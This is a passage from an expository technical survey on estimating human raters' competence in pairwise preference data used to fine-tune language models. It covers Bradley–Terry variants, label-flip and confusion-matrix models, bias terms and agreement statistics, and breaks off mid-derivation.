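# Learning from noisy pairwise preferences when the raters' competence is unknown

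## Pairwise preferences, and why raters get them wrong

Learning from pairwise preferences trains language models, the systems that generate text for chat assistants, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. A developer shows a person a question with two answers, records which one the person prefers, and repeats this many thousands of times with many people. The people are called *raters*, and one rater's verdict on one pair is a *label*. Training on the labels makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers raters preferred.

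Some raters make far more mistakes than others. Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key to check raters against, so a developer who wants to trust careful raters more than careless ones has to estimate their *competence* from the labels themselves. Competence here means how well a rater's labels track the true quality of the answers. Estimating it also helps a developer judge how informative a preference dataset is, since ten thousand labels from people who mostly guess carry much less information than the same number from people who rarely make mistakes.

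### From labels to a fine-tuned model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and developers then train it on example answers people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good example answers are expensive, and that tone or creativity is hard to pin down in a single correct answer. People can often pick the better of two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one.

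The older way to fine-tune a model on raters' labels is to train a *reward model* first. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the *reward* of an answer. They train this network until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher reward. It can then score answers that no rater has seen. The language model being fine-tuned then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring ones. The reward model is an approximation, and some answers score well only because of its flaws, so a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

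The newer method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), dates from 2023. It adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the labels, without a separate reward model.

Developers could instead ask raters to score each answer alone, say from 1 to 5. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites controlled experiments in which comparing was less mentally demanding than scoring. Scores are also coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters did both, and when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

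That point about the rater's job doesn't show that comparisons train better reward models, though. The same team tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with an agreed better answer. A model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0% right, and one trained on plain comparisons got 91.5%. The team reached 93.7% by training the score-trained model further on comparisons, with more weight on strong preferences.

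### The Bradley–Terry model

Both routes need a rule that connects rewards to labels. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Only the difference $r_1 - r_2$, the *reward gap*, matters. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing.

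Liu and colleagues use a pair of answers from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of human feedback on many language models. One model, asked who the South African president is, answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. Suppose the second answer has a reward of 2 and the first a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the preference model predicts that $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, of labels will favour Ramaphosa. It predicts 50% at a gap of 0 and 95% at a gap of 3.

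Even a rater who follows the model's formula exactly will therefore pick the lower-reward answer 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and more often when the gap is smaller.

To train a reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the labels at hand most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the question behind label $i$, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_i^{-}$ is the other answer. If the current gap on a pair is 1, a label that agrees with it adds 0.31 to the loss and a contrary label adds 1.31. The contrary label also has a larger gradient with respect to the gap, 0.73 in magnitude compared with 0.27, so the gradients cancel when 73% of the labels on the pair agree with the gap.

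DPO uses the same loss with a substitute for the reward. For the penalised objective of the older route there is an exact solution, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write out: the ideal fine-tuned model $\pi$ multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Solving for the reward gives $\alpha \log \big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the question alone, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels in a reward gap, so the loss for one label becomes

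$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}|x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^{-}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}|x)}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, if a model has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other, the implied gap is 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% preference.

Both sums run over labels, and neither includes who gave them. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models for differences between raters, criticizes the standard objective for dropping the rater's index and so fitting an average rater who may not resemble any actual one. Halpern and colleagues describe this as assuming that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around one truth. Rater identities are often lost even before training, because when several raters judge the same pair, it is standard to keep only the majority verdict, as Zhang, Wang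 and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences*.

Random votes make the gap between two answers look smaller than it is. Suppose the true gap is 2, so that under the Bradley–Terry formula a careful rater prefers the better answer 88% of the time. If half the labels come from someone who tosses a coin, the better answer gets only 69% of the votes, which implies a gap of 0.8. Real votes show a similar compression. On *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for one, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81.2% of a sample of contests. Two experts who judged the same contests preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9% of them. Under the same formula, the users' votes imply an average gap of about 1.5 and the first expert's about 2.1.

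### How raters go wrong

Coin-tossing at least leaves the order of the two answers intact. Other errors don't, so it matters where a wrong label comes from.

Some labelling errors come from haste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that time pressure encourages snap judgments. A rater paid per label may also guess on purpose, since a two-second label earns as much as a five-minute one. Other guessing is more innocent. Drawing on survey research, Ghafouri and colleagues note that people answer questions on which they have no view, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers close to random. A rater choosing between two routine greetings may likewise have no preference. *Rater State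 Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels also shift with the rater's state during the work, in which case a single competence score per rater would be too coarse.

Raters also make mistakes because they lack knowledge, and thinking for longer may not help. A rater who doesn't know who governs South Africa may well prefer the crisp wrong answer to the hedged right one. *Chatbot Arena* compared users' votes with experts' and attributed most of the extra disagreement to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Knowledge also varies by subject. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) removed questions containing code from the *HelpSteer2* dataset because their raters had no expertise in it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired separate pools of raters and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in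 software engineering for code.

Raters can also prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as its position on the screen. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raters favoured the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This gap may not be a bias, because stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often, and the raters' separate helpfulness scores show a similar gap. A developer can in any case turn position bias into random error by shuffling the order, so that a rater who always picks the left-hand answer is right half the time.

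Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't remove a preference for longer ones, because an answer's length is the same in either position. Wang, Dong and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on comparisons alone may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, since longer answers tend to be more helpful.

Finally, a malicious rater deliberately picks the worse answer. Such labels do more damage than guesses if a developer takes them at face value. But if the rater reliably picks the worse answer, a developer who notices can reverse the labels and learn from them.

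Adding more raters per pair will average out errors from haste and guessing, which can favor either answer, but not a taste or a gap in knowledge that most raters share. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency can also skew results in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were judging harm rather than choosing between answers, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to pairwise labels.

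### How often raters agree

Without an answer key, the usual way to check raters is to give several of them the same pair and count how often they agree. The raw agreement rate overstates how reliable the raters are, because two people choosing by coin toss would agree half the time. Statisticians therefore use chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α, which are 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

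In *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic judges of AI agents, three raters labelled 150 pairs. They were unanimous on 77 and split two to one on 73. Only one of the three pairings of raters agrees in a split vote, so the average pairing agreed on 67.6% of pairs. That is 17.6 of the 50 possible points above chance, or 0.35, which matches the reported alpha of 0.350. Agreement varied widely between pairings, from a κ of 0.12, barely better than chance, to 0.63, which a single average doesn't show.

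Raw and chance-corrected agreement also differ widely on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). *Rating Roulette* (2025) recomputed agreement between MT-bench's human raters and found 82.7% raw agreement but an alpha of only 0.478.

MultiPref has the most useful design for comparing kinds of rater. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on it, each of its 10,461 pairs has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers, with 227 raters in total. About 26% of the labels are ties. NVIDIA has used more raters for each version of its HelpSteer dataset. The first *HelpSteer* (2023) used about 200 raters in the United States, with one per answer. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000, with at least three per answer. HelpSteer3-Preference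 used more than 6,400 from 77 countries and regions, with three to five for each of its 40,476 pairs.

| Dataset | Who judged | Measure | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, first turn | Expert-level raters | Raw, ties left out | 81% | Zheng and colleagues |
| MT-bench, first turn | Expert-level raters | Raw, ties included | 63% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | Crowd against experts | Raw | 72–83% | *Chatbot Arena* |
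| Chatbot Arena | Expert against expert | Raw | 79.4% and 89.8% | *Chatbot Arena* |
| MultiPref | Experts and crowd together | Weighted κ | 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, scores turned into preferences | Crowd | Weighted κ | 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | Crowd | Weighted κ | 0.489 | Wang, Bukharin and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | Crowd | Weighted κ | 0.878 | Wang, Bukharin and colleagues |
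| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Mostly specialists and general raters | Weighted κ | 0.890 | Wang, Zeng and colleagues |
| PADMÉ | Three raters | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.350 | *PADMÉ* |

The weighted κ in the table is for graded labels ("slightly better", "much better") and penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so it isn't directly comparable with the other measures.

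Filtering inflates the agreement in the HelpSteer rows, so they shouldn't be read as a leap in competence. For both preference datasets, the NVIDIA teams kept only the three labels per pair that were closest to each other and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. For HelpSteer2-Preference, they also dropped the 22% of pairs where the remaining labels averaged out to no preference. If five people chose between two options by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement. HelpSteer's six-grade scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The unfiltered values, between about 0.27 and 0.49, are a better guide to how raters behave, and the newest data look similar. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each conversation turn, and all five agreed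 on roughly a quarter of the turns.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Gao and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on noisy preferences, state that 19–37% of the preferences that crowd workers provide are noisy, meaning that they disagree with the ground truth. They credit Zheng and colleagues, and in their summary of noise rates they attribute the range to MT-bench. Zheng and colleagues report that two human raters agreed on MT-bench 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them, so the raters disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The range therefore seems to measure how often raters disagreed with each other, not how often they were wrong. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, and not crowd workers. Zheng and colleagues describe them as more skilled than the average crowd worker.

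The two rates differ even in the simplest case. Suppose two raters are each right with probability $p$ (their *accuracy*) and err independently. They are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree on 81% of pairs, their accuracy is about 89%, so about 11% of their labels are wrong, rather than the 19% on which they disagree. The 37% can't be converted this way, because much of it may come from pairs where one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner.

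Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model with DPO on labels they had deliberately corrupted. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the fine-tuned model's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. They found that the type of noise made little difference, but none of their three types made errors depend on a feature of the answers, such as length.

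Agreement is most misleading when raters share the same errors. Two raters who always choose the longer answer agree on every pair, but they are right only when the longer answer is better. Anything that pushes raters towards the same verdict raises agreement, whether or not the verdict is right. When a human rater on MT-bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment, and in 34% of cases the rater was willing to switch. Some of those raters had presumably missed something, while others may just have found GPT-4 persuasive, and the agreement rate can't distinguish between these cases.

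Raters can also disagree without either being wrong. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the 10–20% disagreement between its experts to questions without a right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and they examined samples of these pairs by hand to find out why. Differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the causes (κ just under 0.6). They count a liking for detail as a legitimate preference, but a developer who wants the reward to measure correctness would count some of the same labels as mistakes.

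## How a rater's competence is written into the probability of a label

The Bradley–Terry formula gives every rater the same chance of picking the better answer. To let raters differ, researchers add one or more numbers per rater, and where they add them determines which kinds of mistakes the model can represent. If a model cannot represent the mistakes a rater really makes, fitting it will distort the rewards or another rater's score. In the formulas below, $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$ is the reward gap and the subscript $k$ marks the rater.

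### Deliberateness

The simplest change multiplies the gap by a number that belongs to the rater:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\beta_k \Delta)$$

This number, β, is the rater's *deliberateness*. A rater with β = 0 picks each answer half the time, whatever the gap between them. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and as β rises further the rater gets closer to always picking the better answer. A rater with a negative β is an adversary, who tends to pick the worse answer. Researchers often call this formula the Boltzmann-rational model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) keeps β between −1 and 1 and treats a rater at 1 as perfect.

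The same formula follows from an account of noisy perception, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) give in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*. Each rater forms a rough estimate of an answer's reward, equal to the true reward plus random noise divided by β, and picks the answer with the higher estimate. The noise is new at every comparison. If it follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, and the formula above comes out exactly. Jin and colleagues call this the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Normally distributed noise gives their heterogeneous Thurstone model instead:

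$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta_k \Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After a rescaling of β, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so little hangs on the choice between them.

Jin and colleagues get negative values of β by assuming that an adversary ranks answers by a constant minus the true reward. The size of β then measures the rater's skill, and its sign measures honesty. A rater with a large negative β can tell which answer is better and picks the other one.

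Labels reveal only the product of β and the reward gap. If every reward doubles and every β halves, all the probabilities stay the same. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the scale by centring the rewards on zero and setting their root mean square to 1. *Relatively Rational*, a workshop paper on the same model, points out that when raters share the same rewards, labels can show that one rater is twice as deliberate as another, but not how deliberate either is in absolute terms. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a developer has to assume that the raters are honest on the whole.

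β can't account for a steady rate of mistakes on obvious pairs, because for any β above 0, the chance of a wrong label shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Suppose a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 but clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. On pairs with a gap of 6, about 5% of this rater's labels are wrong, whereas β = 1 predicts 0.25%. The β that fits those pairs is about 0.5, which makes the rater look much worse on hard pairs than they are. At a gap of 1, it predicts that 62% of their labels will be right, but the true figure is 71%.

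### Flipped labels

*Crowd-BT*, a model from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, puts the rater's number outside the logistic function:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \eta_k\, \sigma(\Delta) + (1 - \eta_k)\, \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The weight η is the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference, and 1 − η is the *flip rate* ε. The labels are distributed as if the rater reached an ordinary Bradley–Terry verdict and then reversed it with probability ε, however large the gap between the rewards. At η = 0.5 the formula gives 50% for any pair of rewards, so the rater's labels don't affect the estimated rewards. At η = 0, the value for a consistently malicious rater, a label favoring one item counts as evidence for the other.

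The weight η differs from accuracy because Chen and colleagues use "true preference" to mean a verdict drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, not the answer with the higher reward. Even a rater with η = 1 therefore picks the lower-reward answer on some pairs.

Rearranging the formula gives

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = (1 - 2\varepsilon_k)\, \sigma(\Delta) + 2\varepsilon_k \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so a rater who reverses 20% of verdicts produces the same labels as one who tosses a coin on 40% of pairs and judges the rest properly. As long as ε is below one half, no quantity of labels can show whether the cause was sabotage or inattention.

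The table gives the chance of picking the better answer for a careful rater and two less competent ones.

| Reward gap | Careful rater (β = 1, no flips) | β = 0.5, no flips | Crowd-BT weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Close pairs barely distinguish low deliberateness from flipping. Near a gap of zero both curves are almost straight lines, with slopes of β/4 and (1 − 2ε)/4, so a rater who flips 20% of labels looks just like one with β = 0.6. For the two raters in the table, the curves cross at a gap of about 1.9. At a gap of 3 they are still only five percentage points apart, and a developer who knew the gaps would need roughly 300 labels to tell the raters apart by two standard errors. At a gap of 6, the rater with low deliberateness prefers the better answer 95% of the time and the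 one who flips labels does so 80% of the time, so about 30 labels are enough. Clear-cut pairs are therefore useful for learning how a rater goes wrong, even though they add little information about which answer is better, since almost everyone already knows.

On real data, comparing a single pair of models doesn't show whether raters have a lower β or flip some of their labels. On Chatbot Arena, users picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13b less often than the experts did. If the first expert has β = 1 and every contest has the same gap, either a β of 0.69 or a flip rate of 10% explains the users' lower rate.

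The two models also assign different losses to a label that contradicts the estimated rewards. With β = 1, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 6 adds about 6 to the loss, and the penalty keeps growing with the gap. With a flip rate of 0.2 in Crowd-BT, no label can add more than about 1.6, so a few careless labels on obvious pairs distort the rewards less. However, Crowd-BT can't represent a rater who struggles with close pairs but never mislabels an obvious one, because the flip rate is the same for every pair.

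Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT departs from the noisy-perception account, and that it doesn't extend easily to rankings of three or more items. For labels on pairs the second complaint matters little. A developer who suspects both kinds of error can combine them:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \varepsilon_k + (1 - 2\varepsilon_k)\, \sigma(\beta_k \Delta)$$

This model needs two parameters per rater, and the two can be estimated separately from the labels only if the rater has judged both close and clear-cut pairs.

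### A confusion matrix for each rater

None of these formulas allows for a verdict of "about equal", which raters often give. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, reports 29.4% ties in a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations. In UltraFeedback, a preference dataset scored by GPT-4 rather than people, 17.0% of pairs had identical quality scores.

A *confusion matrix* handles ties by listing how often a rater gives each possible label for each possible truth. The idea goes back to a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preferences, with three verdicts: answer 1 is better, the two tie, or answer 2 is better. The entry in row $t$ and column $l$ is

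$$C^{(k)}_{tl} = P(\text{rater } k \text{ gives label } l \mid \text{the true verdict is } t)$$

Each row sums to 1, which leaves six free numbers per rater. The model also includes the share of pairs for which each verdict is true.

One of their examples is a rater who avoids committing. Such a rater might have this matrix, with rows and columns in the order answer 1, tie, answer 2:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.45 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.45 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}$$

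When one answer is better, this rater picks it only half the time. But when the rater picks either answer on such a pair, the choice is right ten times out of eleven. Huang and colleagues later reduce each matrix to one reliability score, the average of its diagonal, which is 0.63 here. A rater who never calls a tie, and who picks the better answer 95% of the time when there is one, also scores 0.63, so the score doesn't distinguish the two raters even though their matrices differ.

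Without ties, the matrix has two rows and two columns. If its two error rates are equal, that shared rate is the rater's flip rate. If they differ, the rater favours one position. For example, a rater might be right 90% of the time when the better answer is on the left and 60% when it is on the right.

The confusion matrix has no term for how hard a pair is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts it with GLAD, a 2009 model that gives each rater one ability score and each item one difficulty score. But GLAD assumes that errors are symmetric, so it can't describe a rater who favors one label, which a confusion matrix can. The formula with β needs no separate difficulty term because a smaller gap already makes a pair harder to label.

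Huang and colleagues' claim that their reliability scores account for difficulty seems too strong. They argue that a rater who labels many ambiguous pairs is not unfairly penalized, because they estimate the matrices and the true verdicts together. The tie category will absorb some of the close pairs, but among pairs with a true winner, the matrix has the same error rates at a gap of 0.2 as at a gap of 3. A rater who happened to receive more of the close pairs will therefore still look less reliable.

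### Knowledgeability

A rater can judge sharply and consistently and still be wrong, because the rater has a mistaken idea of what makes an answer good. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, give this error its own parameter. They describe each answer by a list of features $a$, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features, $\langle a, \theta \rangle$, where θ holds the true weights. The rater doesn't know θ and uses perceived weights ϑ instead:

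$$\vartheta \sim N\left(\theta,\ \frac{I}{\lambda^2}\right), \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(\beta \langle a_1 - a_2,\ \vartheta \rangle\big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so each perceived weight differs from the true one by an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1/λ. The parameter λ is the rater's *knowledgeability*, and as it grows, the perceived weights approach the true ones. Deliberateness now measures how sharply the rater's choices depend on the perceived gap, which may differ from the true gap.

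Suppose that only two features count in the earlier question about the South African president: correctness, with a true weight of 2, and crispness, with a true weight of 1. The right answer is hedged, so it has one unit of correctness and no crispness. The wrong answer has one unit of crispness and no correctness. The true gap is therefore 1 in favour of the right answer. Among raters with λ = 1, the perceived gap has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and 24% of them perceive the wrong answer as better. At λ = 4, the share falls to 0.2%.

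One of the unlucky raters might give correctness a weight of 1.2 and crispness 1.7, which makes the perceived gap −0.5. If this rater has β = 2, the chance of picking the right answer is 27%. Raising β to 10 lowers it to under 1%. Being more deliberate makes a rater more accurate only when the perceived gap favors the right answer.

More labels from the same person won't help here, although they would help with a rater who is merely careless. Suppose the unlucky rater, who has the wrong weights and β = 2, and a careless rater, who has the true weights and β = 0.5, each label 101 pairs with the same feature difference as this one. The careless rater picks the better answer 62% of the time, so the majority of their labels will favour it with a probability of about 99%. The majority of the unlucky rater's labels will almost certainly favour the worse answer.

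Low β and low λ differ in when the randomness enters. Low β adds an independent random error to each label, and these errors cancel as labels accumulate. Low λ produces one random error before the rater starts work, and that error affects every label. A developer who collects more labels from this rater therefore gets a more precise estimate of the rater's own incorrect weights.

Agnihotri and colleagues use a single draw of ϑ for a whole dataset, as if one expert had labelled it. Suppose instead that each of $m$ raters has a separate draw and gives $n$ labels. If β is known, averaging the raters' estimates of one weight leaves a variance of roughly

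$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{v}{n} + \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

where $v$ is the contribution of one label's randomness, which depends on β and on the choice of pairs. Collecting more labels per rater shrinks only $v/n$. With one rater at λ = 1, the standard deviation never falls below 1, however many labels that rater gives. With 100 such raters the floor is 0.1.

If each rater gives only one label, the data can't show whether a rater's errors persist or change with every comparison. A newly drawn rater with a very high β picks the better answer with probability $\Phi(\lambda\Delta / \lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert)$, where the denominator measures how much the two answers' features differ. For a given pair, the Thurstone model gives the same curve, even though its errors come from noise that changes with every comparison. Distinguishing the two requires several labels from the same rater.

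Adding raters cancels out their mistakes only if those mistakes are centred on the truth. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) states that an irrelevant feature causes only random error if raters' weights on it average zero, and bias otherwise. The formula for ϑ assumes there is no such bias because it centres every rater on θ, so it can't describe a liking for crispness that most raters share.

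The formula also treats each rater as equally uncertain about every feature, which is unlikely to hold for someone who can check a computer program but not a medical claim. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that λ can also measure how closely one user's preferences match those of the general population. A low λ then reflects a difference in taste rather than mistakes in the labels.

### Position, length and group

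When a developer knows which irrelevant feature might sway a rater, the formula can include it. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, do this in a model called *FactorBT*:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = c_k\, \sigma(\Delta) + (1 - c_k)\, \sigma\big(\langle x, w_k \rangle\big)$$

With probability $c_k$, rater $k$ judges the answers on their merits, following the standard Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the rater reacts only to irrelevant features of the task. The list $x$ describes those features (for instance, +1 if answer 1 is on the left and −1 if it is on the right), and $w_k$ describes how strongly the rater responds to each.

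Consider a rater who judges on the merits 60% of the time and otherwise picks whatever is on the left. At a gap of 1, this rater picks the better answer 84% of the time when it is on the left and 44% when it is on the right. Over a shuffled set of pairs the average is 64%, the same as for the Crowd-BT weight of 0.8 in the table. Crowd-BT has no term for position, so it can only model the rater as flipping a fifth of the labels. FactorBT counts a vote for the right-hand answer in full, because it must have come from judgment, and treats a vote for the left-hand answer as weak evidence.

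The loss is larger when the bias is stronger. Bugakova and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT gives heavily biased raters a weight near 0.5, so it ignores all their labels, including any based on the items' quality.

FactorBT was tested on 13,856 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. Simulated raters who always picked the left-hand passage were then added until there were as many of them as real people. FactorBT's ranking stayed accurate, while the other methods' rankings got worse. FactorBT was also the most accurate before the simulated raters were added, which the paper interprets as a sign that the real raters had a position bias too.

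A second test compared the first page of Google's search results with the fifth page from Yandex, which ran both the study and the platform that supplied the raters. Once the team had added enough raters who favoured the left-hand result, only FactorBT and the plain Bradley–Terry model still ranked Google's page higher. In another search dataset, half of the simulated raters favoured the left-hand result and half favoured Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both ranked the better system higher, but Crowd-BT was more stable, and Bugakova and colleagues leave the reason open.

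*NoisyBradleyTerry*, ready-made software from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, implements a simpler version of the same idea. It estimates each rater's skill and their probability of choosing the left-hand item.

FactorBT treats each label as either a judgment or a reflex. *BARP*, a 2024 model whose formula Shejole and colleagues restate, lets the bias and the merits act together by adding the bias to the gap:

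$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(\Delta + h_k (g_1 - g_2)\big)$$

Here $g$ is 1 for an answer in some group, such as long answers, and 0 for any other, and $h_k$ is how much rater $k$ favors that group. If the group is long answers, a rater with $h = 1$ picks each answer half the time when a short answer is better than a long one by 1, and picks the short answer 88% of the time when it is better by 3. A large enough gap always overcomes the bias in BARP, but not in FactorBT, where a rater who judges on the merits 60% of the time and otherwise picks the longer answer will never choose a better short answer more than 60% of the time.

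BARP cannot detect a bias that all raters share toward a property of the answers, such as length. Adding 1 to the reward of every long answer and subtracting 1 from every rater's $h$ leaves each probability unchanged. A developer can therefore learn from the labels that one rater likes length more than another does, but has to decide separately how much an unbiased rater would like it. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can appear on the left for one rater and on the right for another. BARP also gives every rater the same deliberateness, so it cannot represent a rater who simply guesses.

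### Competence that varies by subject

A single number per rater also assumes that the rater is equally good at everything. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, drop this assumption and let β depend on the pair:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(\beta_k(y_1, y_2)\, \Delta\big)$$

In their experiments each rater has a centre of expertise, and β falls away from it in the shape of a bell curve:

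$$\beta_k(y_1, y_2) = \exp\left(-\lVert s\,(z - c_k) \rVert^2\right)$$

The vector $z$ describes the two options together, $c_k$ is the centre of the rater's expertise, and $s$ sets how narrow that expertise is. At the centre, β is 1, so the rater picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1. One width from the centre, β is 0.37 and the rater picks the better option 59% of the time. At two widths, the rate is barely above 50%.

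This leaves some pairs outside every rater's field, especially pairs whose two options come from different fields. The problem is milder for language models because two answers to a chat question are usually about the same subject. It can still arise if, for example, one answer to a question about medical software has a bug in its code and the other gives a wrong dose.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on simulated control tasks with four simulated raters. When the training algorithm sent each pair to the rater with the highest β instead of a random one, the average final score over five runs rose from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole and from 259 to 890 for walking. The pole-balancing scores varied widely between runs. The algorithm also received each rater's true β, which no developer has for real people, so the gains show how much choosing expert raters could help if developers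 could measure expertise.

Their formula assumes that a rater judging a subject far from their expertise has a β near zero and so guesses, choosing each option about equally often. But someone who knows little about a subject may instead have firm, wrong ideas about it, like the rater who prefers the crisp answer on South Africa. To describe that person, a developer would need to let λ vary by subject, so that the perceived weights are close to the truth for some features and far off for others.

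Each refinement adds parameters that a developer has to estimate from one rater's labels, which are often few. MultiPref has about 184 labels per rater on average, which could be enough to estimate a confusion matrix or a few separate values of β. HelpSteer3-Preference has more raters but, going by its published counts, only about 19 to 32 labels for each. Splitting those across ten subjects would leave two or three labels per subject.

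## Estimating competence from several raters' votes on the same pairs

Accuracy is the easiest kind of competence to estimate, because it takes only one number per rater and doesn't involve the rewards. If several raters label the same pairs, a developer can estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing the right answers. The calculation assumes that raters err independently, meaning that one rater's mistake on a pair doesn't change the chance that another rater gets it wrong.

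### From agreement to accuracy

For two raters with different accuracies, $p_i$ and $p_j$, the earlier formula for the agreement rate becomes

$$A_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

The formula becomes simpler with $b = 2p - 1$, a rater's advantage over guessing, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right:

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = b_i b_j$$

One agreement rate isn't enough to find two accuracies. If two raters agree on 74% of pairs, then $b_1 b_2 = 0.48$, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%, or 85% for both. A third rater adds one unknown and two more agreement rates. Multiplying two of the products and dividing by the third then leaves a single rater:

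$$b_1^2 = \frac{(b_1 b_2)(b_1 b_3)}{b_2 b_3}$$

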